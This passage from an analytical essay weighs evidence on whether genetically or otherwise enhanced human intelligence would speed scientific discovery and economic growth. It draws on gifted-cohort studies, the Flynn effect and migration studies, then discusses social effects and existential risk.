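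Lubinski and Benbow also describe 320 people from Stanley's study and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, all of whom scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. The table compares these two groups with the wider top 1 percent. The tenure figure for the top 1 percent comes from *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, which followed two earlier groups from Stanley's study into middle age.

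| Group | Has a doctorate | Has a patent | Has tenure at a research university |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 1–2% | 1% | Very few |
| Top 1 percent | 30% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) | 37% | 9% | 4.3% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (Stanley's study) | 44% | 15% | 7.5% |

The figures come from groups of different ages, and the top 1 percent includes some of the ablest participants, so only the rough pattern is reliable. Contrary to Chollet, ability still matters far above an IQ of 130, but the advantage is moderate. The cut-off for the top 1 in 10,000 is about 20 IQ points above the cut-off for the top 1 percent, and people above the higher cut-off were at most twice as likely to have a patent as people above the lower one.

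If every 20 points doubled a researcher's output, a gain of 30 points would nearly triple it and a gain of 50 would multiply it by more than five. The growth model's ten million researchers, each nine times as effective as an ordinary one, would need a gain of more than 60 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because the share of people with any patent doesn't measure how many patents each person holds (one member of the Duke group held 43) or what the patents are worth.

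Ability may also be only part of the reason high scorers succeed. A child who does well on the SAT at 12 often has educated parents, good schools and a strong interest in the subject. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that able children succeed only because they stay in education longer. It compared 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those who had scored higher in mathematics at 13 were more likely to have patents or scientific publications. Differences in drive or family connections could still explain part of this.

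A harder problem is generalizing from one person to a population. When a university appoints a brilliant mathematician to a chair, it turns other candidates away, so the mathematician's success partly replaces someone else's. Making everyone more able would not by itself create more chairs. But counting only personal successes leaves out what the mathematician's students and readers go on to do.

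### A plateau among top earners

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, describes as popular but apparently false the belief that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. The best recent evidence for something like it comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the Swedish army's test for conscripts. Ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In announcing the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck and social background probably play a major role at the top.

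Finland and Norway show no such plateau. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. The top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation above middling earners, and the link between earnings and ability was steepest at the top. In an earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö found that 29 percent of men in the top 1 percent of earners had the highest of nine possible test grades. In Sweden that share fell steeply among the very highest earners, a difference Terviö could not explain.

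Neither result can show whether people with an IQ of 170 contribute more than people with an IQ of 130. An army that sorts conscripts into nine grades normally gives the top grade to the highest-scoring 4 percent, so everyone with an IQ above about 126 gets the same grade. Pay is also a poor measure of contribution, since a banker may earn ten times as much as a mathematician. On invention, Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that used the same Finnish tests. About 7 percent of men with the top score in visual reasoning had patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median.

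Studies of successful people can also make the benefits of ability appear to level off because of how those people were selected. Suppose a laboratory hires anyone who is either brilliant or extremely hard-working. Its less brilliant scientists will all be extremely hard-working, so an observer there might conclude that brilliance makes no difference. Similarly, height is a weak guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, although few people of average height become professionals. Stanley's study partly avoids this problem by selecting people in childhood, before they had succeeded or failed.

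All these studies cover only the present range of human ability. The children in the top 1 in 10,000 had estimated IQs of around 160, whereas much of the interest in augmentation concerns people at 190 or above. The children also grew up in a world where people like them were rare, so their careers show only what one more exceptional person achieves among ordinary colleagues. A society with millions of such people could be very different.

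### The renaissance that nobody noticed

Average test scores have already risen by about as much as a strong amplification programme would aim for. Publishers of IQ tests regularly reset the average to 100, which hides any change, but when researchers give different generations the same test, each generation scores higher than the last. This is the Flynn effect, named after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data on nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points per decade. A person with an average score in 1910 would score about 70 by today's standard.

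In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), Flynn reported IQ gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. The Dutch army gave nearly all young men the same test of abstract patterns for decades, and their average rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. If scores rose by that much across the whole range, the share of young men above 130 on the old scale grew from 2 percent to 25 percent, and the number above 150 grew more than fiftyfold. Flynn argued that this should have produced "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked". He searched French and Dutch periodicals and found no report of one, and the number of Dutch patents had fallen. He concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

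In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), James Flynn showed that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on questions that ask how two things are alike, but only about 4 points on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. He thought modern life had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a villager in 1900 might have replied that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the test gives credit for saying that both are mammals. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues analysed five sets of scores from different periods and found that a rise in the general ability behind all the questions could not explain the gains. This means that the same score in different generations does not measure quite the same thing.

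Others think the renaissance did happen and people haven't noticed it. Robert Howard, an Australian psychologist, argued in a 1999 paper that real ability had probably risen, citing younger top chess players and growing numbers of scientific papers and patents. The second half of the twentieth century also brought the structure of DNA, the microchip and the moon landings. But wealth, longer schooling and bigger research budgets would have increased discovery even if people had grown no cleverer. Young chess players also had better books and coaches, and eventually computers.

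Economic growth doesn't show which view is right. Over the twentieth century, American income per person kept growing at about the same rate while scores rose, which is some evidence against the view that a 30-point gain would transform growth. But ideas were probably getting harder to find over the same period, and rising ability may have helped keep growth from slowing. We can't know, because we can't observe how fast income would have grown if scores had stayed flat.

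Geniuses may also have remained as rare as before. Flynn's calculation, like the earlier estimates of how many augmented people would exceed 190, assumes that the whole curve shifts together. In 1989, Thomas Teasdale and David Owen found large gains among low-scoring Danish conscripts but a stable share of very high scorers. Better food and schooling might well do most for people who had lacked them. But in 2011, Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found that mathematics scores among the top 5 percent of American 12- and 13-year-olds had risen about as fast as everyone else's. If the Danish pattern was typical, it would explain why there was no renaissance, and the lack of one would be little evidence about what would happen in a world with more geniuses.

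Genetic enhancement would probably have different results from the Flynn effect. Rising scores, and the recent falls in some countries, come from changes in how people live. In 2018 Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both a rise and a fall in scores among Norwegian brothers born in different years, so changes in which families have children don't explain the trends. Embryo selection and editing would use genetic differences between people of the same generation. Those differences affect many mental abilities together, including vocabulary and arithmetic, and are associated with the differences in achievement that Stanley's study recorded. That study is therefore the better guide to what a genetically enhanced person might do. The Flynn effect mainly shows that even a much higher average score need not bring a proportionate rise in achievement.

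### Chemists who fled Germany

Migration is a cleaner test because it can change the number of brilliant people in a field within a few years, for reasons unrelated to the field. In April 1933, a Nazi law removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. Many of the dismissed scientists went to the United States.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured how émigré chemists affected American invention. They used patents from 1920 to 1970 to identify the émigrés' fields of chemistry, and compared these with fields where other German chemists worked but no émigré did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent more in the émigrés' fields.

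To check whether the émigrés had simply moved into fields that were about to grow, the economists used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, chosen before they knew they would have to leave. The increase was still substantial. Established inventors did not become noticeably more productive, and most of the increase came from people who were new to those fields. Max Bergmann, a protein expert who lost his post in Dresden, shows how this could happen. He set up a laboratory at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, where William Stein and Stanford Moore, two young Americans who would share a Nobel Prize in 1972, learned the subject.

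Waldinger's studies of the universities these scientists left fit the same explanation. Brilliant people seem to help their students more than their colleagues. German doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers if their departments lost eminent professors, but Waldinger found no clear drop in the output of the colleagues who stayed.

The 31 percent figure comes from comparing fields, so it could overstate the effect on invention as a whole. If a young chemist took up proteins because of Bergmann and would otherwise have worked on dyes, protein research gained a chemist that dye research lost. The study cannot show how often this happened.

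### Mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

A second migration had a very different result. The Soviet state had long restricted its mathematicians' travel and contact with the West, and the two sides had developed different strengths. Soviet mathematicians were especially strong in differential equations, for example, while Americans did more work in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States.

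*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compares Americans who worked in areas of Soviet strength with Americans in areas where few Soviet émigrés worked. After 1992 the first group published less than the second. Its members were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of the highest impact. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

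The difference probably arose mainly because chemistry could expand and mathematics could not. Chemical companies could hire more researchers whenever research was profitable, and American universities and laboratories expanded enormously between the 1930s and the 1960s. Mathematicians in the 1990s depended mostly on university posts and on space in a limited set of journals. The number of posts hardly changed, so hiring a Soviet mathematician usually meant not hiring an American.

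The two studies also counted different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moser and her colleagues counted patents by all American inventors, including newcomers to a field, and found that established inventors gained little. Borjas and Doran concentrated on people already working in mathematics, and found that those closest to the Soviets lost. The arrival of brilliant colleagues did not make established researchers more productive in either case, but chemistry still gained because it could take in new people.

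Famous scientists can discourage newcomers as well as attract them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A field with many brilliant leaders might therefore be harder for others to enter, unless the leaders compete with one another and back different ideas.

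The number of published papers may also be the wrong measure of what the Soviet mathematicians brought. Journals with limited space print about the same number of papers whether the papers are good or excellent. American mathematicians gained access to decades of Soviet results, which could have been valuable even if the number of papers stayed the same.

The gain from augmented people would depend on the number of research jobs as well as the number of researchers. If the number of jobs stayed fixed, augmented people would mostly replace less able researchers, and the world would gain only the difference in their output. But augmented children would arrive over decades, giving universities and companies far more time to expand than American mathematics departments had in 1992.

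Both migrations were tiny compared with the millions of augmented people some writers imagine. The migrants were also trained adults, whereas augmented children would need teaching. They brought knowledge that Americans lacked as well as unusual ability, and the studies cannot separate the effects of the two. Augmented people would not bring new knowledge in this way, because they would grow up with the same textbooks as everyone else.

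### Whether someone else would have found it

Additional brilliant people would matter less if others would soon have made most of their discoveries anyway. Ogburn and Thomas used their list of simultaneous inventions to argue that progress depends on the state of knowledge more than on great minds. The sociologist Robert Merton took the idea further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton suspected that even a discovery made by one person would usually have been made by others too, if they had not heard about it and stopped their own work.

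Merton still gave genius an important role. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, 30 in total, also made independently. Each discovery could have happened without Kelvin, but replacing him would have taken a group of able people. Merton concluded that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser talents. This fits the growth model, which adds up people's ability, and suggests that genius mainly makes discoveries happen sooner.

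Luck could produce a similar list even if no discovery were inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price made this point in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples would have no taker, 368 would have one, 184 would have two and 61 would have three, which is close to Merton's pattern. In this model, many discoveries have only one discoverer by chance, and would have been missed without that person.

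The same picture shows how much more a larger crowd would find.

| People reaching for 1,000 apples | Apples taken | Apples that two or more people reach for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 865 | 594 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the apple-picking analogy, ten times as many blindfolded people take only 58 percent more apples, because they mostly reach for the same ones. Real researchers can avoid one another's projects, and each discovery tends to open up new questions. But many augmented researchers arriving at once would still duplicate a lot of work unless they spread out into neglected subjects.

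Making a discovery sooner can be very valuable. If a new drug saves 100,000 lives a year, finding it ten years sooner saves a million more people. Making every discovery ten years sooner would be a level effect worth ten years of progress, but the lists suggest that another discoverer is often less than ten years behind. Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858.

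An early discovery does not help if nobody takes it up. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within a few months of one another. His work therefore hardly changed when genetics began. A society with many people of his ability might have included readers who took up his work. This is one way abundant talent could achieve more than the same number of isolated geniuses.

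The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery. The economist Don Patinkin objected in 1983 that historians often credit people with discoveries they mentioned only in passing, not as their central message. Counting only central messages would shorten the lists and make individuals look more important.

Even a perfect list would have the selection problem that spoils Chollet's examples, because it can include only discoveries that at least two people made. It would omit any discovery that only one person in a century could have made, and any that is still beyond everybody, although people of much greater ability would matter most for these discoveries.

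## What widespread enhancement would do to society

Augmented people would change who does which work, who governs and how people regard one another. The extent of these changes would depend on how many people were augmented. Only a small elite might use the technology. People might instead use it to different degrees, creating a broad continuum of ability. Or nearly every child born after a certain date might be augmented.

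People already alive would gain little ability in any of these cases, because the strongest methods work before birth. But even if every child born from 2045 onwards were augmented, most voters would be unaugmented until about 2090, assuming that half of all adults are over 45 by then.

### Competing for rank

Some benefits of ability depend on rank, such as winning one of a fixed number of university posts. Ability can also benefit other people, as when a new medicine cures patients who could never have invented it.

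The table shows how augmentation would affect competition for the best 1 percent of jobs if employers hired strictly by test score. In the elite case, one person in 1,000 gains 30 IQ points. In the continuum case, a third of people gain nothing, a third gain 10 points and a third gain 30. In the near-universal case, 95 percent gain 30 points.

| Who is augmented | Chance of a top job without augmentation | Chance with a 30-point gain |
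|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 100 | n/a |
| Small elite | 1 in 104 | 1 in 3 |
| Broad continuum | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Nearly everyone | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 95 |

Wide access to augmentation almost removes the advantage of having it, but makes going without it a much greater disadvantage. The spread of literacy had a similar effect. An illiterate farmer was at little disadvantage when few people could read, but illiteracy shut people out of most jobs once employers assumed that everyone could. Employers also value experience and contacts, which would protect older workers without augmentation for a while.

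Competition could also push people into enhancing themselves. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, calls this a soft form of coercion, because people may have to do it just to keep their standard of living. He adds that governments might make enhancement compulsory if it clearly raised productivity, since a similar belief helped make primary schooling compulsory. But he doubts that every competitive harm is wrong. If a student who cannot afford the latest textbook takes a drug that helps her learn, her classmates lose only an advantage that was arguably unfair.

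### Vinge's sinister elite

A small augmented elite would barely affect most careers. In the example above, augmented people would hold about 4 percent of the best 1 percent of jobs, but about a third of the best 1 in 10,000, which include the most powerful positions in government and business.

Vinge feared such an elite because humans evolved a habit of deadly competition. He thought much of the deadliness might no longer be necessary, since losers today can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. But an adult cannot copy an advantage that someone else received as an embryo. The adult's future children could receive it, though only if access were open.

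Narrow access could also tempt people who had always followed society's rules to break those rules, because nobody could stop them. This is one reason Benson-Tilsen prefers wide access, which would strengthen the majority that enforces the rules.

Society could keep augmented offenders in check without augmenting most people. It would need enough augmented police officers, auditors and journalists to keep up with the offenders. These people would also have to side with the majority, which is less likely if nearly all of them come from rich families and went to the same few schools. A stronger majority is not always good, because majorities have often persecuted people who were harming nobody.

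### Two castes or a continuum

The film *Gattaca* (1997) shows a society divided into genetically selected "Valids" and "In-Valids", who cannot get the best jobs. According to Prospect, some advocates of genetic screening want it to be free for everyone so that this doesn't happen.

In the discussion below *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Benson-Tilsen calls a split into two groups quite unlikely within the next few generations. Clinics would adopt the methods slowly and publicly, giving governments time to regulate and other families time to gain access. As the newest methods grew stronger, more families would start using the older, milder ones. Parents would also want different things for their children. Nobody could aim for a precise result, because the genetic effects that parents can currently select for explain only about 20 percent of the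 differences in IQ. Chance, upbringing and people's own choices would still make their children differ from one another.

He concedes that this last point is not very persuasive without numbers. The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points among both augmented and unaugmented people.

| Average gain in IQ points | Chance that a random unaugmented person outscores a random augmented one |
|---|---|
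| 6.5 | 38% |
| 15 | 24% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 90 | 1 in 90,000 |

Because of imprecision, the two groups would overlap heavily after a small gain, partly after a gain of 30 points, and hardly at all after a gain of 90. A 90-point gain would bring the average to the level at which Benson-Tilsen expects a much better outlook for humanity. After a gain that large, there would be a continuum only if many families chose intermediate gains.

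Castes could also form without a large difference in ability. Live Science (2026) warns that parents might expect more of children they had selected as embryos, that these children might later look for partners who were also selected, and that everyone else might face discrimination. This could happen even if the genetic scores were poor predictors, because it depends on what people believe about them. If selected people mostly married one another and selected their own children's embryos, a small initial gap could grow.

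Price would influence which distribution came about. In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen guesses that creating an embryo with a strongly improved genome could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000. American public schools spend about that much on one pupil in a year or two. He suggests that governments offer vouchers for reproductive technology in general, but not for particular genetic choices, which he doesn't want governments to control. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, think enhancement might benefit society so much that subsidising it for the poor would make economic sense, as it does for education. They also note that restrictions can make access less equal. When healthy people can get a drug only from a sympathetic doctor, it goes to those with good connections.

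### Benefits that spread

*The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements* (2011), by Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, argues that enhancement would help the economy by reducing losses, raising individual earnings and benefiting society as a whole. Some estimates of these gains come from research on lead poisoning. Economists had calculated how much a country loses when lead in drinking water lowers intelligence by a few points, and Bostrom and Roache infer that a gain of the same size would be worth about as much.

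*Consider raising IQ to do good* estimates the value of one IQ point at about 1 percent of a person's wages, while IEET's *Smart Policy* cites a study that found 2.1 percent for men and 3.6 percent for women. American employees earn well over $10 trillion a year, so at 1 percent per point, a 3-point rise in the American average would be worth more than $300 billion a year.

However, wages are an unreliable guide to how much a whole society would gain. An able person may earn more by getting a job that someone else would have had, and this part of the benefit disappears when everyone improves. The value of ability also depends on a person's surroundings. *Effects of Increases in IQ in India on the Present Value of Lifetime Earnings* estimates that one extra IQ point would add only tens to hundreds of dollars to an Indian worker's lifetime income.

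Iodine provides more direct evidence. According to Practical Ethics, populations that lack it score 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points lower than others. American companies began selling iodised salt nationwide in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that it raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues compared people born just before and just after the change, in areas with more and less deficiency, and found that iodised salt raised incomes by 11 percent. Because the salt was cheap and nearly everyone ate it, it did not create a separate caste of enhanced people.

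People who were already adults did less well. Feyrer and colleagues found that deaths from thyroid disease rose after salt iodization began, mostly among older people in iodine-deficient areas. Iodine also only corrected a deficiency, so we can learn little from its success about making healthy people exceptional.

### Whether smarter societies cooperate better

The economist Garett Jones argues in *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011) that intelligence matters far more for nations than for individuals. Within a country, people who score 15 IQ points higher earn about 15 percent more, while a 15-point difference between countries' average scores goes with a 150 percent difference in productivity. A 3-point rise in a country's average would therefore raise output by about 3 percent based on the individual figure, or 20 percent based on the national one.

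He suggests four reasons for the difference. Intelligent people tend to save more, which gives their country more capital. They seem more likely to vote for policies that favour markets and trade. With some delicate products, one worker's mistake ruins everyone's work, so small differences in skill have large effects. And intelligent people cooperate more in experiments.

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. In 2008, Jones combined results from many American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, but Eugenio Proto and colleagues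 later found a similar pattern among students grouped by their scores on a reasoning test. The groups started out about equally cooperative, but cooperation then rose in the high-scoring groups and fell in the others.

This is fairly good evidence that ability helps people see the value of a lasting relationship. It does not show that they would use this ability for everyone's benefit, since people can also cooperate at others' expense, as companies do when they fix prices.

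The comparison between countries is much weaker evidence. It relies on scores that the psychologist Richard Lynn collected, and Jones acknowledges that some came from whatever classrooms were available. In a discussion of *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement to end poverty*, one critic calls such data "shoddy at best, fraudulent at worst". The author replies that international school tests give similar results. Even with better data, the correlation would not show what causes what. Jones himself reviews studies linking lead, arsenic and poor nutrition to lower scores, so poverty probably explains part of it.

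The figure of 150 percent also seems too high in light of history. American scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century. If every 15 points multiplied productivity by 2.5, that rise would have multiplied it by more than six. American income per person grew about sevenfold, so electricity, engines and every other invention would have contributed almost nothing. Either most of the rise in scores did not reflect real ability, or richer countries score higher largely for reasons other than the effect of ability on income.

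*Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth*, by Jones and Joel Schneider, has a similar problem. It associates each extra point of national IQ with 0.13 percentage points of extra growth a year. At that rate, a 30-point rise should have added almost 4 points to American growth, which stayed close to 2 percent. The estimate compares countries that started with similar incomes, so it may mainly reflect how fast poor countries caught up by adopting existing technology, a kind of growth that isn't available to the world's leading economies.

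### Jobs for unaugmented people

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* predicts that a person with an IQ of 100 would remain employable for a long time. Augmented people would be expensive to create and would need as much food as anyone else. They could also explain a task to an ordinary colleague more easily than an AI could if it worked in a form people cannot read. They would need the same air, water and temperature as other people, so they would have little reason to make the world unlivable for others.

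The economic part of this argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they are relatively best at. Suppose an augmented engineer can design ten parts or process 20 orders in a day, while an ordinary worker can design one part or process ten orders. The engineer is better at both. But in the time each takes to process ten orders, the engineer could design five parts and the worker only one. Both therefore gain if the worker processes the orders and the engineer designs the parts.

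Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but not that the worker can live on the wage. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the lorry, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Cheap machines might likewise push wages below what it costs to keep a person alive, but augmented people could not, because they would be too expensive to do routine work for less than that.

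Wide access to enhancement would probably help ordinary workers' pay. When engineers are plentiful, their pay falls relative to that of the electricians and builders they need. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that educated Americans' pay advantage shrank between 1915 and 1950 as schooling spread. A small augmented elite could keep charging high prices for its rare skills, whereas millions of augmented people would have to compete with one another. If AI could do routine work cheaply, though, it would threaten ordinary workers' jobs whether or not anyone was augmented.

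### Employment without influence

People can keep their jobs and still lose influence over how society is run. Millidge expects society to come to depend on its enhanced members' decisions, and the argument about wages doesn't rule this out. Even Vinge's most hopeful future allows for it. He wrote that unaltered people might have "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", which suggests that someone else would be in charge.

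Douglas describes how such a loss of influence could seem legitimate. Most people accept that adults may run a democracy even though children cannot vote in it and some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand it. People with much greater abilities might claim the same right to set up a political system too complex for everyone else.

Today's adults could reply that they understand politics well enough to have a vote, even if others understand it better. Modern democracies already give the same vote to people whose IQs differ by 60 points or more. Ordinary voters would also outnumber augmented ones for decades. But they might vote on proposals that only augmented people could write or assess, and then their influence would depend on whom they trusted.

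### Equal moral standing

Laws in most countries treat people as equals despite their unequal abilities. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends this by treating personhood as a threshold, above which everyone has the same moral status. On one common view, a person is someone who can reason about what to do, answer for their actions and hold others to account. Enhancement could make people better at these things, but by Buchanan's argument it could not give them a higher moral status.

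In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) argues that enhancement could raise moral status, which he compares to the levels in a language school. Students in an intermediate Spanish class vary in skill, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Likewise, all present humans might share one moral status while much greater minds had a higher one.

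Buchanan is not convinced that there could be a moral status higher than that of persons unless someone can say what it would require. Agar replies that people could not properly describe a status that required a way of thinking they lack. He instead argues by induction from the fact that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks a fourth level probably exists above us.

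Agar's conclusion is disturbing because he assumes that these "post-persons" would always act justly. Most people accept painful experiments on monkeys to find medicines for humans. If post-persons stood above us in moral status as we stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on us. Ordinary people would have no legitimate complaint about the experiments, only about the earlier decision to create post-persons. Agar concludes that nobody should risk creating them.

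Three examples are a small basis for inferring a fourth level, and they do not fit the inference well. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can also answer for their actions. Each step adds a capacity that was missing before, so the pattern suggests a fourth level only if augmented minds would differ from ours in kind. There is little evidence that gains of 30 or 50 points would produce such a difference.

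Another weakness of the comparison with monkeys is that it assumes people are safe from such experiments because nothing ranks above them. They may instead be safe because they can reason and hold others to account, abilities they would keep even if something did rank above them. Agar considers this possibility but thinks our treatment of animals counts against it. However, monkeys never had these abilities. Buchanan's own defence may still be inadequate, as Douglas argued in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), although Douglas also offers a different reply to the worry about harm.

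### Moderate steps

As Brennan (2023) explains in *Weak transhumanism*, Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or just beyond the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. By this definition, a gain of 30 IQ points would be moderate for nearly everyone, but raising people to seven standard deviations above the mean would be radical. Agar fears that radically enhanced adults would lose interest in their earlier lives and in effect stop being the same people. He also fears that ordinary scientists would have to accept discoveries they could not understand.

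Brennan proposes reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, about one per generation. Each generation would find the next familiar and could vote to stop. Changes before birth or in infancy would not threaten anyone's identity, because small children do not yet have settled values or lasting memories. This answers Agar's worry about identity well, and it suits embryo selection, which cannot transform an adult.

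Gradual enhancement does less for people who refuse every step. If a community rejected enhancement, as the Amish reject much modern technology, its members would after several generations live among people far more able than themselves. Brennan accepts this outcome because, he argues, new technology has never needed everyone's consent. He would let individuals catch up in one large step after a careful assessment, despite the risk to their identity. But adults could hardly catch up if the only strong methods work on embryos.

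### Which institutions would adapt

Schools would cope better with near-universal use than with a continuum. If nearly every child gained 30 points, the spread of ability in a class would hardly change, and teachers could set harder work. In the earlier example of a continuum, the standard deviation of ability would grow from 15 points to almost 20. Grouping children strictly by age would then work badly, but schools could group them by attainment, as music teachers already do.

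Careers based on seniority would probably not survive in their present form. A 25-year-old who could outperform most senior colleagues would not wait 20 years for promotion, and employers would compete to hire such people. People who were middle-aged at the time would lose most, because they would have accepted low pay early on in return for later rewards. More productive young workers could make up for some of that loss by paying for better pensions.

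Pensions and insurance would need new rules. BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics issues raised by human enhancement* warns that enhancement could cause these systems to collapse if governments do not rethink them. If selection also reduced disease and lengthened lives, pension funds would have to pay for longer retirements or raise the retirement age. Drug regulation would also need reform if enhancement came in pills. Bostrom and Roache point out that regulators approve medicines for diseases and have no normal procedure for a drug that only helps healthy people think better.

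Courts and property law could change more slowly. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that shared laws would protect everyone. That argument is strongest here, because an augmented child's ordinary parents would need protection from clever fraud as much as strangers would. Ordinary jurors might struggle to judge evidence from augmented experts, but they already struggle with DNA statistics and company accounts. Courts help them by letting each side call its own experts.

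Elections could continue on the same principle, since most voters already rely on parties, journalists and specialists to judge policies they have not studied. This works tolerably when the specialists belong to rival groups that expose one another's mistakes. Augmented people would provide that rivalry if they came from many countries, classes and parties. If they were a small elite with common interests, voters might go on choosing governments without being able to tell whether their choices made any difference.

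## Whether a smarter population would handle dangerous technology better

Augmented people who sped up discovery would bring dangerous inventions sooner as well as useful ones. They might also be better at foreseeing dangers and defending against them. Writers on enhancement disagree about which effect would be larger.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that much of the opposition to raising intelligence comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

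Under the reversal test, anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would make the world worse should consider lowering it instead. If lowering it also seems bad, they must believe that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse, and should explain why. Few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, so it would be a strange coincidence if humanity were already at one. Bostrom and Ord suspect bias in anyone who cannot offer an explanation.

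They also consider the objection that enhancement is too uncertain to risk, and reply that uncertainty includes unexpectedly good results. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or the other benefits that followed, though it could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either.

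Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk in three lines:

1. Making people less intelligent would not lower existential risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for existential risk.
3. Raising intelligence would therefore probably lower existential risk.

He adds that this is not really a proof. One weakness is that inventions do not disappear when ability falls. If people became less intelligent tomorrow, they would still have nuclear weapons but would be worse at looking after them. If people became more intelligent, they might invent new weapons. Either change could increase the danger at any starting level of intelligence, so it would not be a coincidence if both did. More intelligent people might also look after every weapon better, but we can infer little about the size of that benefit from the harm that lowering intelligence would do.

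Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is also less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

### Institutions adapted to present abilities

Benson-Tilsen raises an objection to his own argument in the second part of his essay. Society has adapted to people as they are. Parents and teachers know roughly how to pass on values to ordinary children, and officials know how to detect ordinary lies and mistakes. A fast rise in ability could upset these arrangements. People who wanted to avoid regulation might gain more from the added ability than regulators would, as has happened with tax evasion and pirated films. The present level of intelligence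 might be the safest because institutions fit it.

This is a good reason to worry about rapid change, but a weaker reason to prefer the present level of intelligence, because institutions would presumably have adapted to a different level if it had lasted as long. Bostrom and Ord treat such problems as transition costs, which occur once and bring permanent benefits in return. That answer is convincing for rewriting school curricula or tax codes, but less convincing for existential risk, because a society that destroys itself during a transition never receives the benefits.

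The slow pace of enhancement would help, since most adults would remain unenhanced for decades. Courts and regulators also coped with the twentieth century's rise in test scores, though ability may have risen much less than the scores.

### Good outcomes as narrow targets

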